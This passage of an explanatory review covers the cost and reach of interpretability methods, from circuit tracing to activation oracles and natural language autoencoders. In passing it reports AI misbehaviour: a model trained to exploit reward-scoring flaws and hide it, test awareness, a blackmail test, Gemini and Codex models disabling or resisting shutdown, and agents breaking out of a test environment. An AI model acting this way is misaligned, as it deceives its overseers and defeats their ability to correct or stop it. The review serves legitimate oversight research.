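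Some heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it to the output. The team called them correct letter heads and tried to find out what information they use. On ordinary questions, the team could compress each of the relevant signals in a head to three numbers without losing performance. Two of these signals seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "the third item".

The researchers then replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. If the heads simply picked out the third item, this should have made little difference, but the explanation accounted for only part of what they did. The team also could not explain why the two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when it replaced their activity and let the rest of the model respond, and it had only preliminary evidence about earlier parts of the circuit. It had found the important parts of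 a large model fairly easily but had struggled to understand them.

### Hours per prompt in Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was selling to customers, that traced connections between features instead of attention heads. The team first trained about 30 million sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to stand in for the model's blocks of neurons. For a given prompt, a program then drew an attribution graph showing the active features and how strongly each one affected other features and the output. Researchers read the features' labels and examples, grouped related features, and tested the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

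In one example, researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model output "Sacramento".

Anthropic reported that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. It also reported that it got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even then the graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation. At three hours per prompt, one satisfying account would take about 12 hours, including the failures. At an assumed $75 an hour for a researcher, that is $900, though the cost could be lower because people may well give up sooner on a hopeless graph. Anthropic expected that longer texts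 would require better methods and perhaps help from AI in reading the graphs.

Two months later, participants in an Anthropic research programme released free software for making such graphs. It initially supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and anyone could explore graphs on Neuronpedia's website. The software removed much of the programming work, but people still had to interpret the graphs, and each new model needed its own trained set of features.

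Language models can do some of this reading, but it is hard to tell how well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit for names in GPT-2 small. The answer gets the main classes of heads right and refers to published work and tutorials, but it credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An agent that finds this circuit may be repeating what it saw in training. A fair test needs an unpublished circuit, so either a person must trace one first or a programmer must build a model around a known algorithm, as Conmy and colleagues did for their two tiny transformers.

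### Size of the model or complexity of the behaviour

The labelling cost of a whole network rises with its number of units. For circuits, a rough formula would be

*researcher time = behaviours × parts per behaviour × time per part*

Model size does not appear in it directly. The table compares the three circuits that researchers traced in most detail.

| Study | Subject model | Parameters | Parts they identified | Main gap |
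|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata and colleagues | InceptionV1 | 6.8 million | 10 neurons | many weak connections |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 117 million | 26 attention heads | blocks of neurons, some combinations of heads |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 45 heads and blocks | earlier parts, random letters |

Chinchilla is about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small, but researchers had less than twice as many parts to study (45, compared with 26 heads in GPT-2 small). This comparison makes Chinchilla look easier to study than it was, because the 45 parts cover only the end of its circuit, while the 26 heads cover the whole route from the names to the output. Still, a program ranked all 5,120 of Chinchilla's heads, so the researchers had to study only a few.

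Size can still increase the work indirectly. The first look at GPT-2 medium suggests that a larger model may perform the same task in a more complicated way. Larger models also do more things, so understanding a whole model means tracing more behaviours. The best test would be to compare the hours spent on one behaviour in models of different sizes, but none of these teams reports them. On the available evidence, the time depends more on how complicated the behaviour is and how thoroughly researchers check their account than on the model's size.

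### Labour, access and the choice of model

Labour affected which networks researchers studied, and those who trace circuits say so more plainly than those who label units. The Circuits project chose a network that a group could work through, and had too little time to compare it properly with others. Conmy and colleagues made the same complaint about language models. But some choices were also deliberate. Wang and colleagues wanted a clearly defined task in one model, and InceptionV1 attracted researchers because its neurons were easy to understand.

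Automatic search did not quickly move the field to larger models. In May 2026, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* still examined GPT-2 small on the same task with names. It gives three reasons for using this task: one-word answers are easy to score, the names and sentence patterns can be controlled, and the circuit has already been studied. Each published circuit gives the next team results to compare with its own, which makes an old model more useful even when labour is cheaper.

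Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla with existing methods and needed neither ACDC nor cheap labels. As Google DeepMind employees, they had access to the model's parameters, which were not public, just as Anthropic's researchers had access to Claude's.

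## Turning a model's internal activity directly into text, 2025 to 2026

Labels and circuits give researchers many small descriptions, which they must still combine to explain what a model did with a particular prompt. Newer methods instead train a second language model to put into words the content of the vector that one layer of the subject model computes for a token. Because these methods don't describe units one by one, the number of units, which determined the cost of labelling GPT-2's neurons, no longer matters.

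### Asking questions about a vector

In 2024 Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about such vectors, but only about the instructions the subject model had received. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions of any kind. Their oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. The researcher types a question after a row of placeholder tokens, one for each vector, and a program adds the vectors to the oracle's own activity at those positions:

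*h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|*

Here *h* is the oracle's vector at a placeholder in an early layer, *v* is the vector from the subject model, and the bars stand for length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so vectors from different layers have a similar influence.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- conversations in which the subject model had instructions to, say, talk like a pirate, with questions about its behaviour;
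- seven existing collections of labelled text, turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive;
- ordinary text, where the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose vectors it received.

About 600,000 examples were ordinary text, which needs no labels because the answer is already in the text. Another program generated the conversations. Labelling a million new examples by hand would have cost half a million dollars, at the 50 cents assumed earlier for two minutes' work.

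Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. For example, twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B hinted at a secret word but never stated it. Given the vectors from a conversation that did not contain the word, the oracle named it 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On hidden instructions in Llama 3.3 70B, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best such method scored 52 percent. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no internal access and simply has the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is".

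*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might also do well just by reconstructing the surrounding text from the vectors and answering from that, as any reader of the text could. One test in the 2025 paper guards against this. The team trained subject models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without oracle training. This suggests they got some information from the vectors that was not in the prompt, but most of their answers were wrong, and nothing in the answers showed which were guesses.

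### Checking a description by reconstruction

Training an oracle to answer questions requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoided this requirement by testing whether a description of an activation vector contains enough information to rebuild the vector. The autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The verbaliser turns a vector into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recreate the vector from those paragraphs alone.

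The Anthropic team trained them as follows:

1. They ran the subject model on a large amount of text and saved vectors from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. About 95 percent was ordinary text, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 read some of the passages and described what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. Both parts learned from these descriptions. In early experiments without this step, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text.
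3. The verbaliser then wrote descriptions of new vectors, and the reconstructor turned each description back into a vector. Training made the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.
4. At the same time, the reconstructor learned to make its errors smaller.

The score for the whole system is the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE = 1 − (average of |v − v̂|²) / (average of |v − v̄|²)*

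*v̂* is the reconstruction and *v̄* is the average of all vectors. If the average squared error is 0.3 and the vectors' average squared distance from *v̄* is 1, the score is 0.7. The descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the later training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Nobody had to label a unit or grade a description during training.

The two parts could score well by developing a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The team looked for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

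### An audit of a model with a hidden aim

In the team's largest test, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. The training text included an invented Oxford paper listing 52 supposed flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and hide that it was doing so. The agent had to discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in its scoring.

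Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that when agents had no access to the model's training data, those with the autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time. Those without it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools such as sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder was less useful when agents could search the text that contained the invented paper, because they usually found the paper that way. It also did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

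The verbaliser was a copy of the altered model, so its own parameters contained information from the invented paper. When it mentioned the Oxford study, it may have been drawing on those parameters instead of the vector. This might not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden aim, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the text describes what is in the vector. The tool's output also depended on the choice of layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not the general idea of exploiting the scoring.

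### The price of training and of reading

The table converts reported training times into dollars at the rate assumed earlier, $2 per processor hour. The processors used for Llama were a slightly newer type, and the Gemma figure covers only steps 3 and 4.

| Tool | Subject model | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Qwen3 8B | 10 | $20 |
| Activation oracle | Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | $180 |
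| Natural language autoencoder | Gemma 3 27B | 576 | $1,150 |

The autoencoder took about 17 times as much processor time per billion parameters as the oracles. But it still cost far less than the $21,000 Transluce had spent labelling the neurons of an 8-billion-parameter model. A university group could train it if it could get 16 high-end processors for a day and a half.

If training time grew in proportion to model size, an autoencoder for a model with a trillion parameters would take about 21,000 processor hours and cost 43,000 dollars. This estimate may be too low, since it assumes one successful run and no extra difficulty with larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the computing could be prohibitive at frontier scale. A company that trains such models could still afford many times 43,000 dollars.

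Reading the vectors costs more in the long run:

*reading cost = vectors read × tokens per description × price per token*

The verbaliser is as large as the subject model and writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so describing one token takes roughly 500 times as much computation as processing it with the subject model. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text, which would cost 50 dollars at a hypothetical price of 10 dollars per million tokens. The team considers it impractical to read much longer transcripts in full. The cost of using verbalisers limits how much of a conversation researchers can read, much as the cost of labels limited how many units they could describe.

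Anthropic released its training code and trained autoencoders for open models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a post on Neuronpedia's blog, introduces free access to two of them, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Users can make 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so reading a 10,000-token transcript would take just over five hours. Lin and Chanin also found that the Gemma verbaliser could label some sparse autoencoder features, though they do not know why this works.

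Anthropic also has a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary improvement to it. Once fitted, the lens needs only one matrix per layer, so each reading takes very little computation, but it doesn't produce a connected description. They demonstrate it on Qwen3.6 27B, another open-weight model.

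### Claude before release and in use

Anthropic used the autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes responded in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case it responded in Russian, and the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the only obvious clue. The model still responded in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language.

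This suggested that the training data might contain prompts that had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language. The researchers looked for such data and found it. The example is persuasive because the faulty data exists whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

The team also looked for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, since a model might behave better in a test than in real use. For each conversation, the verbaliser described 50 randomly chosen tokens from the model's responses, and another model checked whether any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports that this method found signs of test awareness in Claude on 26 percent of problems in a popular programming benchmark and in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive actions, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

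In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, its written reasoning mentioned that the scenario might be a test more often than the sampled descriptions did. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the relevant passage. Describing every token would have cost far more.

By December 2026 Anthropic was also using tools that turn internal activity into text as the basis for monitors in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A verbaliser like the one for Opus 4.6 costs 500 times as much to run as the model itself, so it could read only a small sample of what Claude produces. A monitor would have to use it selectively or use something cheaper. Lindsey also reports that the team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks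 and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### Fluent text can still be wrong

A verbaliser's descriptions always sound plausible, even when they are false. While describing a prompt for a poem about a rabbit, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anyone can catch this kind of error by reading the prompt, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning would sound just as plausible, and there is no text to check it against. During training, the reconstruction score rose but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

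The developers reply that the descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. Given a text on Korean historical records, for example, a verbaliser might get the subject right but name a source that the text does not mention. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The team therefore uses the descriptions to form hypotheses and tries to confirm them in other ways.

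One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes to match. The prompt about the rabbit gave the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the description's references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activity. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is better evidence than the text alone, because editing a description unrelated to the model's activity should not have had that effect.

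The reply is reasonable for an investigation where researchers have time to confirm their findings, but less helpful for a monitor that has to judge many conversations quickly. The summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 may also have taught the verbaliser to write what Claude expects a language model to be thinking, and the team acknowledges that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

People did a small amount of checking. Two authors graded 186 descriptions for references to testing and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 percent of them. This shows that the grader classified the descriptions reliably, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions were right about Claude. The authors also graded 22 of the agents' audit reports by hand to adjust the program that scored them.

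### Whose models the tools reached

Neither team cites the price of labels as a reason for its choice of models. Karvonen and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B for the secret-keeping tests because other researchers had already built secret-keeping versions of both. They also trained an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose parameters are private. The co-authors who ran those experiments worked at Anthropic.

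Anthropic had already studied Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku with slower methods before it could turn a model's activity directly into text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, discusses another case, in which Anthropic researchers altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. Opus 4.6 is likewise a frontier model that its owner studied, so cheaper descriptions probably affected how quickly Anthropic could investigate a problem more than which models it studied.

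Outsiders could not have used the same tools on an unreleased model, however cheap the tools were. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

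Researchers outside the large companies are developing similar tools. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes Transluce's plan to train a model on many experiments run on one subject model, so that the trained model can answer questions about the subject model's behaviour.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata for the interpretability company Goodfire, may describe an exception to the pattern of owners studying the largest models. Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata spent months on the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but recommends running experiments on neurons at a scale that only AI agents could manage. If this works on open-weight models of that size, it would be much better evidence that the cost of human labour had kept outsiders studying small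 ones. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and better-designed networks may also have made the neurons easier to understand.

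## How far the models studied lag behind the largest, and why

By 2024 anyone could download a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but most published interpretability research used far smaller ones. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *NNsight and NDIF* by surveying 184 papers. They had built software for studying very large models and wanted to show a need for it. They attribute the gap partly to how hard such models are to run, and do not mention the cost of labels.

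### A survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took their sample of papers from the reference list of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), an overview of methods for studying language models. From its 411 references, they removed surveys, tutorials, papers without experiments, and anything published before 2019. They also removed papers that studied only closed models, custom-built models or networks other than transformers. They then recorded the largest model studied in each of the remaining 184 papers.

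In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight language model released had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model studied in interpretability research. In 2024, it had 10.3 times as many. The figures for released models come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

They also compared the models' capability using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. Among papers published since February 2023, the month Meta released its first Llama models, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent. Only a small group studied models that scored 70 percent or more.

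A paper below the 40 percent mark on MMLU did not necessarily study a tiny model, since the original 7-billion-parameter Llama scored about 35 percent. Research also takes months, so papers from early 2023 could hardly have used models released that February. BERT and similar models mostly had no MMLU scores, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated their scores from those of similarly sized models.

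The selection of papers and models could make the size gap look too small or too large. Recording only the largest model in each paper makes the gap look smaller, as does leaving out custom-built models, which removes tiny ones such as Anthropic's one-layer transformer. Using Epoch AI's database makes the gap look larger, because it lists notable models, which tend to be large. Leaving out papers that studied only closed models, such as Chinchilla and Claude, has the same effect. The sample is also not random, because all the papers come from one reference list, and Ferrando and colleagues concentrated on GPT-type models, which generate text one token at a time.

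The survey also ends too early to show whether cheap labels made a difference. The primer first appeared in May 2024, two months before EleutherAI released its software for labelling features cheaply, so few, if any, of the 184 papers could have benefited from it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for later papers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) covers research up to July 2025, but only on how language models represent grammar. It doesn't compare the models studied with those available. BERT accounts for 30 percent of the results in its database, or 58 percent with its variants included. Interest in the topic peaked in 2022, so many of these results date from years when BERT was newer. In later years, most of the work was on GPT-type models.

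Repeating the MMLU count today could also mislead. Llama 3.1 8B scores above 60 percent, so researchers could study models that pass the 40 percent mark but are no larger than the ones they used in 2023.

### What closed weights explain

Closed weights cannot have caused the 10.3-fold gap, because it is between the open-weight models that researchers studied and open-weight models that they could have downloaded. Closed weights do explain why outsiders rarely study frontier models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that worries about frontier models motivate much of the research.

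In one investigation, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model could prevent the shutdown by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that the conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

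According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The DeepMind team could not investigate why, because those models are closed.

The DeepMind team had the access to examine Gemini's internal activity, but it considered that such methods would take a lot of resources to apply to frontier models. It read the model's written reasoning first and stopped there because that had answered the question.

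### Memory and engineering

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the hardware and engineering work needed to run large models helps explain why the open models studied are smaller than the largest ones available. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory, so researchers have to split it across processors in several machines and adapt their experiments to the split model. This takes engineering skills that many of them lack or would rather use elsewhere.

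The survey supports this explanation only indirectly. Many researchers kept using weak models after better ones became available, so a lack of good models cannot be the whole reason. Memory and engineering may have contributed, but so may habit, software and deliberate choice.

*Prompt Geometry* (November 2026) analyses mathematically how changes to a prompt affect a model's output. It uses GPT-2 small and Qwen3-0.6B, a newer open-weight model with about 600 million parameters, and states that their small size made the analysis feasible. The work took about five hours on one graphics processor, but would have been infeasible on a frontier model.

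Memory does not explain why so many researchers studied models far smaller than their equipment could handle. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that a lab with high-end processors can study models with up to 70 billion parameters. Llama models of that size score well above 40 percent on MMLU, but most of the surveyed papers since February 2023 used weaker models. Some of those researchers probably lacked high-end processors, but the survey did not record their equipment.

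Newer models also pose problems that more memory would not solve. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, changing the activity in one layer can change which experts the router chooses in later layers. Researchers then cannot easily separate the effect of their change from the effect of using different experts. Some layers have 256 experts or more, so a program searching for a circuit also has many more paths to check. GPT-2 has no experts, so researchers who study it avoid both problems.

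### A week with Llama 3.1 405B

A rough budget shows how the cost of running a large model compares with the cost of labelling it. Suppose a university group wants to study Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open-weight model at the time of the survey. In 16-bit form each parameter takes two bytes:

*memory = 405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes*

A typical machine for this work has eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so the group needs two machines. At the $2 per processor hour assumed earlier, renting 16 processors for a week costs

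*16 × 168 hours × $2 = $5,376*

A researcher's time for the same week costs $3,000, assuming 40 hours at the earlier figure of $75 an hour. The group also wants labels for a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features. These cost $26 at the price Paulo and colleagues gave for writing labels, $200 per million.

The next table makes the same comparison for smaller models. It assumes that each autoencoder has 131,000 features and that the labelling model reads the same amount of text for each feature.

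| Subject model | Memory | Processors | Rent for a week | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 GB | 1 | $336 | $26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 1 | $336 | $26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 2 | $672 | $26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 16 | $5,376 | $26 |

GPT-2 small would also run on an ordinary laptop, for no rent at all.

The rent estimate depends on the assumed price, and would double to about $10,750 at $4 an hour. The group could halve the rent by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which would let the model fit on one machine, but this would slightly change the activations the group wants to study.

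Testing each label by detection on 100 examples would add about $770 at Paulo and colleagues' price for the cheaper model. Writing and testing the labels would together still cost about a seventh as much as the rent.

Human labelling would cost more than running the subject model. At two minutes and 50 cents per feature, 131,000 labels would cost $65,500, twelve times the rent. A group that could afford to run this model might therefore have been unable to pay people to label its features. Now that language models write the labels, running the subject model costs far more than labelling.

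The budget doesn't include training an autoencoder, which the group would have to do if nobody had released one. The group would first have to run the subject model on a large amount of text to collect training data. At the rates assumed earlier, all 16 processors would take about two days to process 500 million tokens, the most that Ghosh and colleagues used. Training an autoencoder with 131,000 features on that data would take less than two hours.

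With 10 billion tokens, collecting the data would take 39 days and cost about $30,000 in rent. The size of the subject model therefore matters much more for collecting the data than for training or labelling the features. All these times are optimistic, because it is hard to keep 16 processors fully in use when a model is spread over two machines.

Setting up the model could cost as much as renting the machines. If the researcher needed two extra weeks to get it running, that would add $6,000 in salary, plus rent for any machines standing idle.

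### Sharing one copy of a large model

Researchers can reduce these costs by sharing a copy of a model that is already running. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two tools for this. NNsight is a free software library for writing experiments on the inside of a model, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs those experiments on its own machines. An experiment works as follows:

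1. The researcher writes code that specifies which activations to read or change.
2. NNsight records these instructions as a graph of operations, without running the model.
3. It sends the graph to NDIF, which has already loaded the model.
4. NDIF carries out the instructions while the model processes the prompt, and sends back only the results that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, the code raises the activations of three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B while the model completes the prompt "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie". Raising the activations takes three lines of code, and the researcher can run them on NDIF's machines by changing one setting.

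Several people can use the same copy of a model because each user's changes apply only to that user's request. If 20 groups shared the two machines in the earlier example, each would pay about $270 a week instead of $5,376. They would also avoid most of the setup work, which the rent does not include.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested NDIF on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The time they needed to load their own copy of a model grew almost in proportion to its size. NDIF already had the model loaded, but sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

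Petals, an earlier service, runs a model across volunteers' computers. To change an activation in the middle of the model, a researcher has to receive the vectors, alter them on a local computer and send them back. NDIF makes the change where the model is running, and was much faster in a test of such experiments.

By 2021, Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon for experiments on large models. Each user needed a separate copy of the model, which was expensive, but the company's researchers did not have to build their own tools. Outside researchers got a comparable public service only several years later. The delay supports the view that engineering difficulties held outside researchers back, though Anthropic's researchers also had more processors.

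The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, and early users tried it on Llama 3.1 405B in a pilot programme. NDIF gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to offer similar access to their own models, and believe companies could do this without revealing the parameters.

### Tools and earlier results

Some researchers choose small models even when they could run larger ones, because the tools for small models are better. TransformerLens, a popular free library for studying GPT-style models, comes with a dozen tiny transformers and ready-made access to their parts. In 2025 it worked best with models up to about 9 billion parameters, although a version for larger models was in testing.

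In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' comparison, TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, and the other libraries took 5 or 6. That difference is unlikely to decide which model someone studies, so the software's influence probably comes more from the examples and tutorials written for it, many of which use GPT-2 small. But developers also write software for the models that people already study, so the preference for small models also partly shaped the tools.

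Earlier results also influence which models researchers study. *Prompt Geometry* used GPT-2 small partly because it was the standard base model in similar earlier studies, which made it a useful check on the results from Qwen. *The Grammar of Transformers* attributes the focus on BERT partly to its early availability and its suitability for many questions. Cheaper labels don't weaken either reason.

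Orgad and colleagues add that journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring any practical use. Demonstrating a new method takes less time on a small model, and repeating the demonstration on a large one often does little for a researcher's career. This would help explain why researchers studied models much smaller than their equipment could handle, although Orgad and colleagues use it to explain the field's lack of practical impact, not the size of its models.

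### Starting small on purpose

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in 2022 that researchers had much to gain from studying transformers with only one to four layers. To make this easier, he trained the twelve tiny models that come with TransformerLens. Such models have few steps between input and output, so researchers have less to work out.

The main argument for this strategy is that some circuits recur in larger models. For example, researchers found induction heads in a two-layer transformer, and then in every larger model they examined. These attention heads continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" before, they make "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. Knowing about induction heads also helped researchers explain how GPT-2 small picks a name.

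Researchers can also learn from small models how to study large ones. Work on tiny transformers clarified how attention heads pass information to each other, and researchers later applied the same ideas to larger models. Nanda acknowledged that some techniques carried over less well, but said his own guess was that enough would. He recommended testing each finding on larger models instead of assuming that it held.

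The strategy gives researchers a reason to study small models that is unrelated to the price of labels. Researchers following it would move to larger models once they understood the small ones, but the survey shows little sign of this by 2024. Perhaps tiny models were harder to understand than Nanda had hoped, or researchers stayed with them for convenience.

### Whether findings carry over

Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2025 that most interpretability research had covered only three families of models: convolutional image networks, language models like BERT, and language models like GPT. It was unclear how far the findings would hold for other families. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that even the full set of available models is not a representative sample, because organisations built them for particular research or commercial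 purposes. Checking a result on all of them would therefore not show that it holds for language models in general.

The same paper recommends Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models that come with saved versions from different stages of training. Researchers can use these models to check whether a finding depends on the random starting point or the stage of training. The models in both families are far smaller than frontier models, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether a finding holds in much larger models.

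The tasks researchers choose may limit their findings as much as model size does. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies of language models examine the prediction of a single token, whereas people use these models to write long answers. In the experiment with Mary and John, for instance, the model only has to predict one name. Orgad and colleagues consider such simple settings valuable for controlled tests but warn that the results may not apply in practice.

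Researchers have tested a few findings on several models. *Prompt Geometry* got similar results for GPT-2 small and Qwen3-0.6B, which differ in depth, width and training, and presents this as evidence that its findings generalize. But both models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the findings hold for frontier models.

Larger models are not always harder to study. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three kinds of circuit in six models and finds that the attention mechanism's design mattered more than the number of parameters. In the older design, which GPT-2 uses, every attention head computes all its own signals. In many newer models, groups of heads share some signals, so the models need fewer computing resources to run.

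In the newer design, each circuit was concentrated in one or two heads and changed little with the input, and switching off those heads reliably broke the circuit. In models of similar size with the older design, the circuits involved more heads and varied with the input. Six models are a small sample, and they may differ in other ways that affect their circuits. Still, the result suggests that GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models partly because of its design, and that researchers may even have made their work harder by continuing to study it.

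### The turn to more realistic subjects

By 2025 Nanda's own team had become more sceptical of small models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure progress on tasks with a clear result, such as discovering a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. It would use complicated methods only if simple ones failed.

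The team no longer generally recommends GPT-2 small for exploration. It considers such models so different from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. It still thinks good projects on them are possible, but wants a stronger reason for each.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to this change. It had spent much of 2024 on them, and for months it measured success by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity. This taught the team little about whether autoencoders were useful. On concrete tasks, autoencoders helped the team discover unexpected things about a model, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

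Better models also let researchers study new questions. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when it was being tested and behaved better as a result. He says researchers could not have studied this properly a year earlier because models did not yet do it to the same degree. Cheaper labels would not have made it possible to study this behaviour in GPT-2.

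The method that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 also needed hardly any annotation. The researchers measured the difference in the model's activity between two contrasting prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity in later tests, apparent misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 percent. They didn't have to pay for descriptions of millions of features, because they needed only one direction and already knew what they wanted it to mean, but they needed access to Claude's internal activity.

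Orgad and colleagues made a similar appeal in 2026, asking researchers to judge their work by whether it helps people make decisions. Their checklist recommends testing methods on large models and realistic data. They report that reviewers at a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability judged that 21.8 percent of the submitted papers offered too little that anyone could act on. The workshop's purpose was to encourage such uses, so the share could well be higher elsewhere.

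Critics worry that this approach will crowd out more fundamental research. A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* describes the older approach as a slow bet that understanding networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. A reader who commented on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have achieved less if they had pursued only plans likely to work within ten years.

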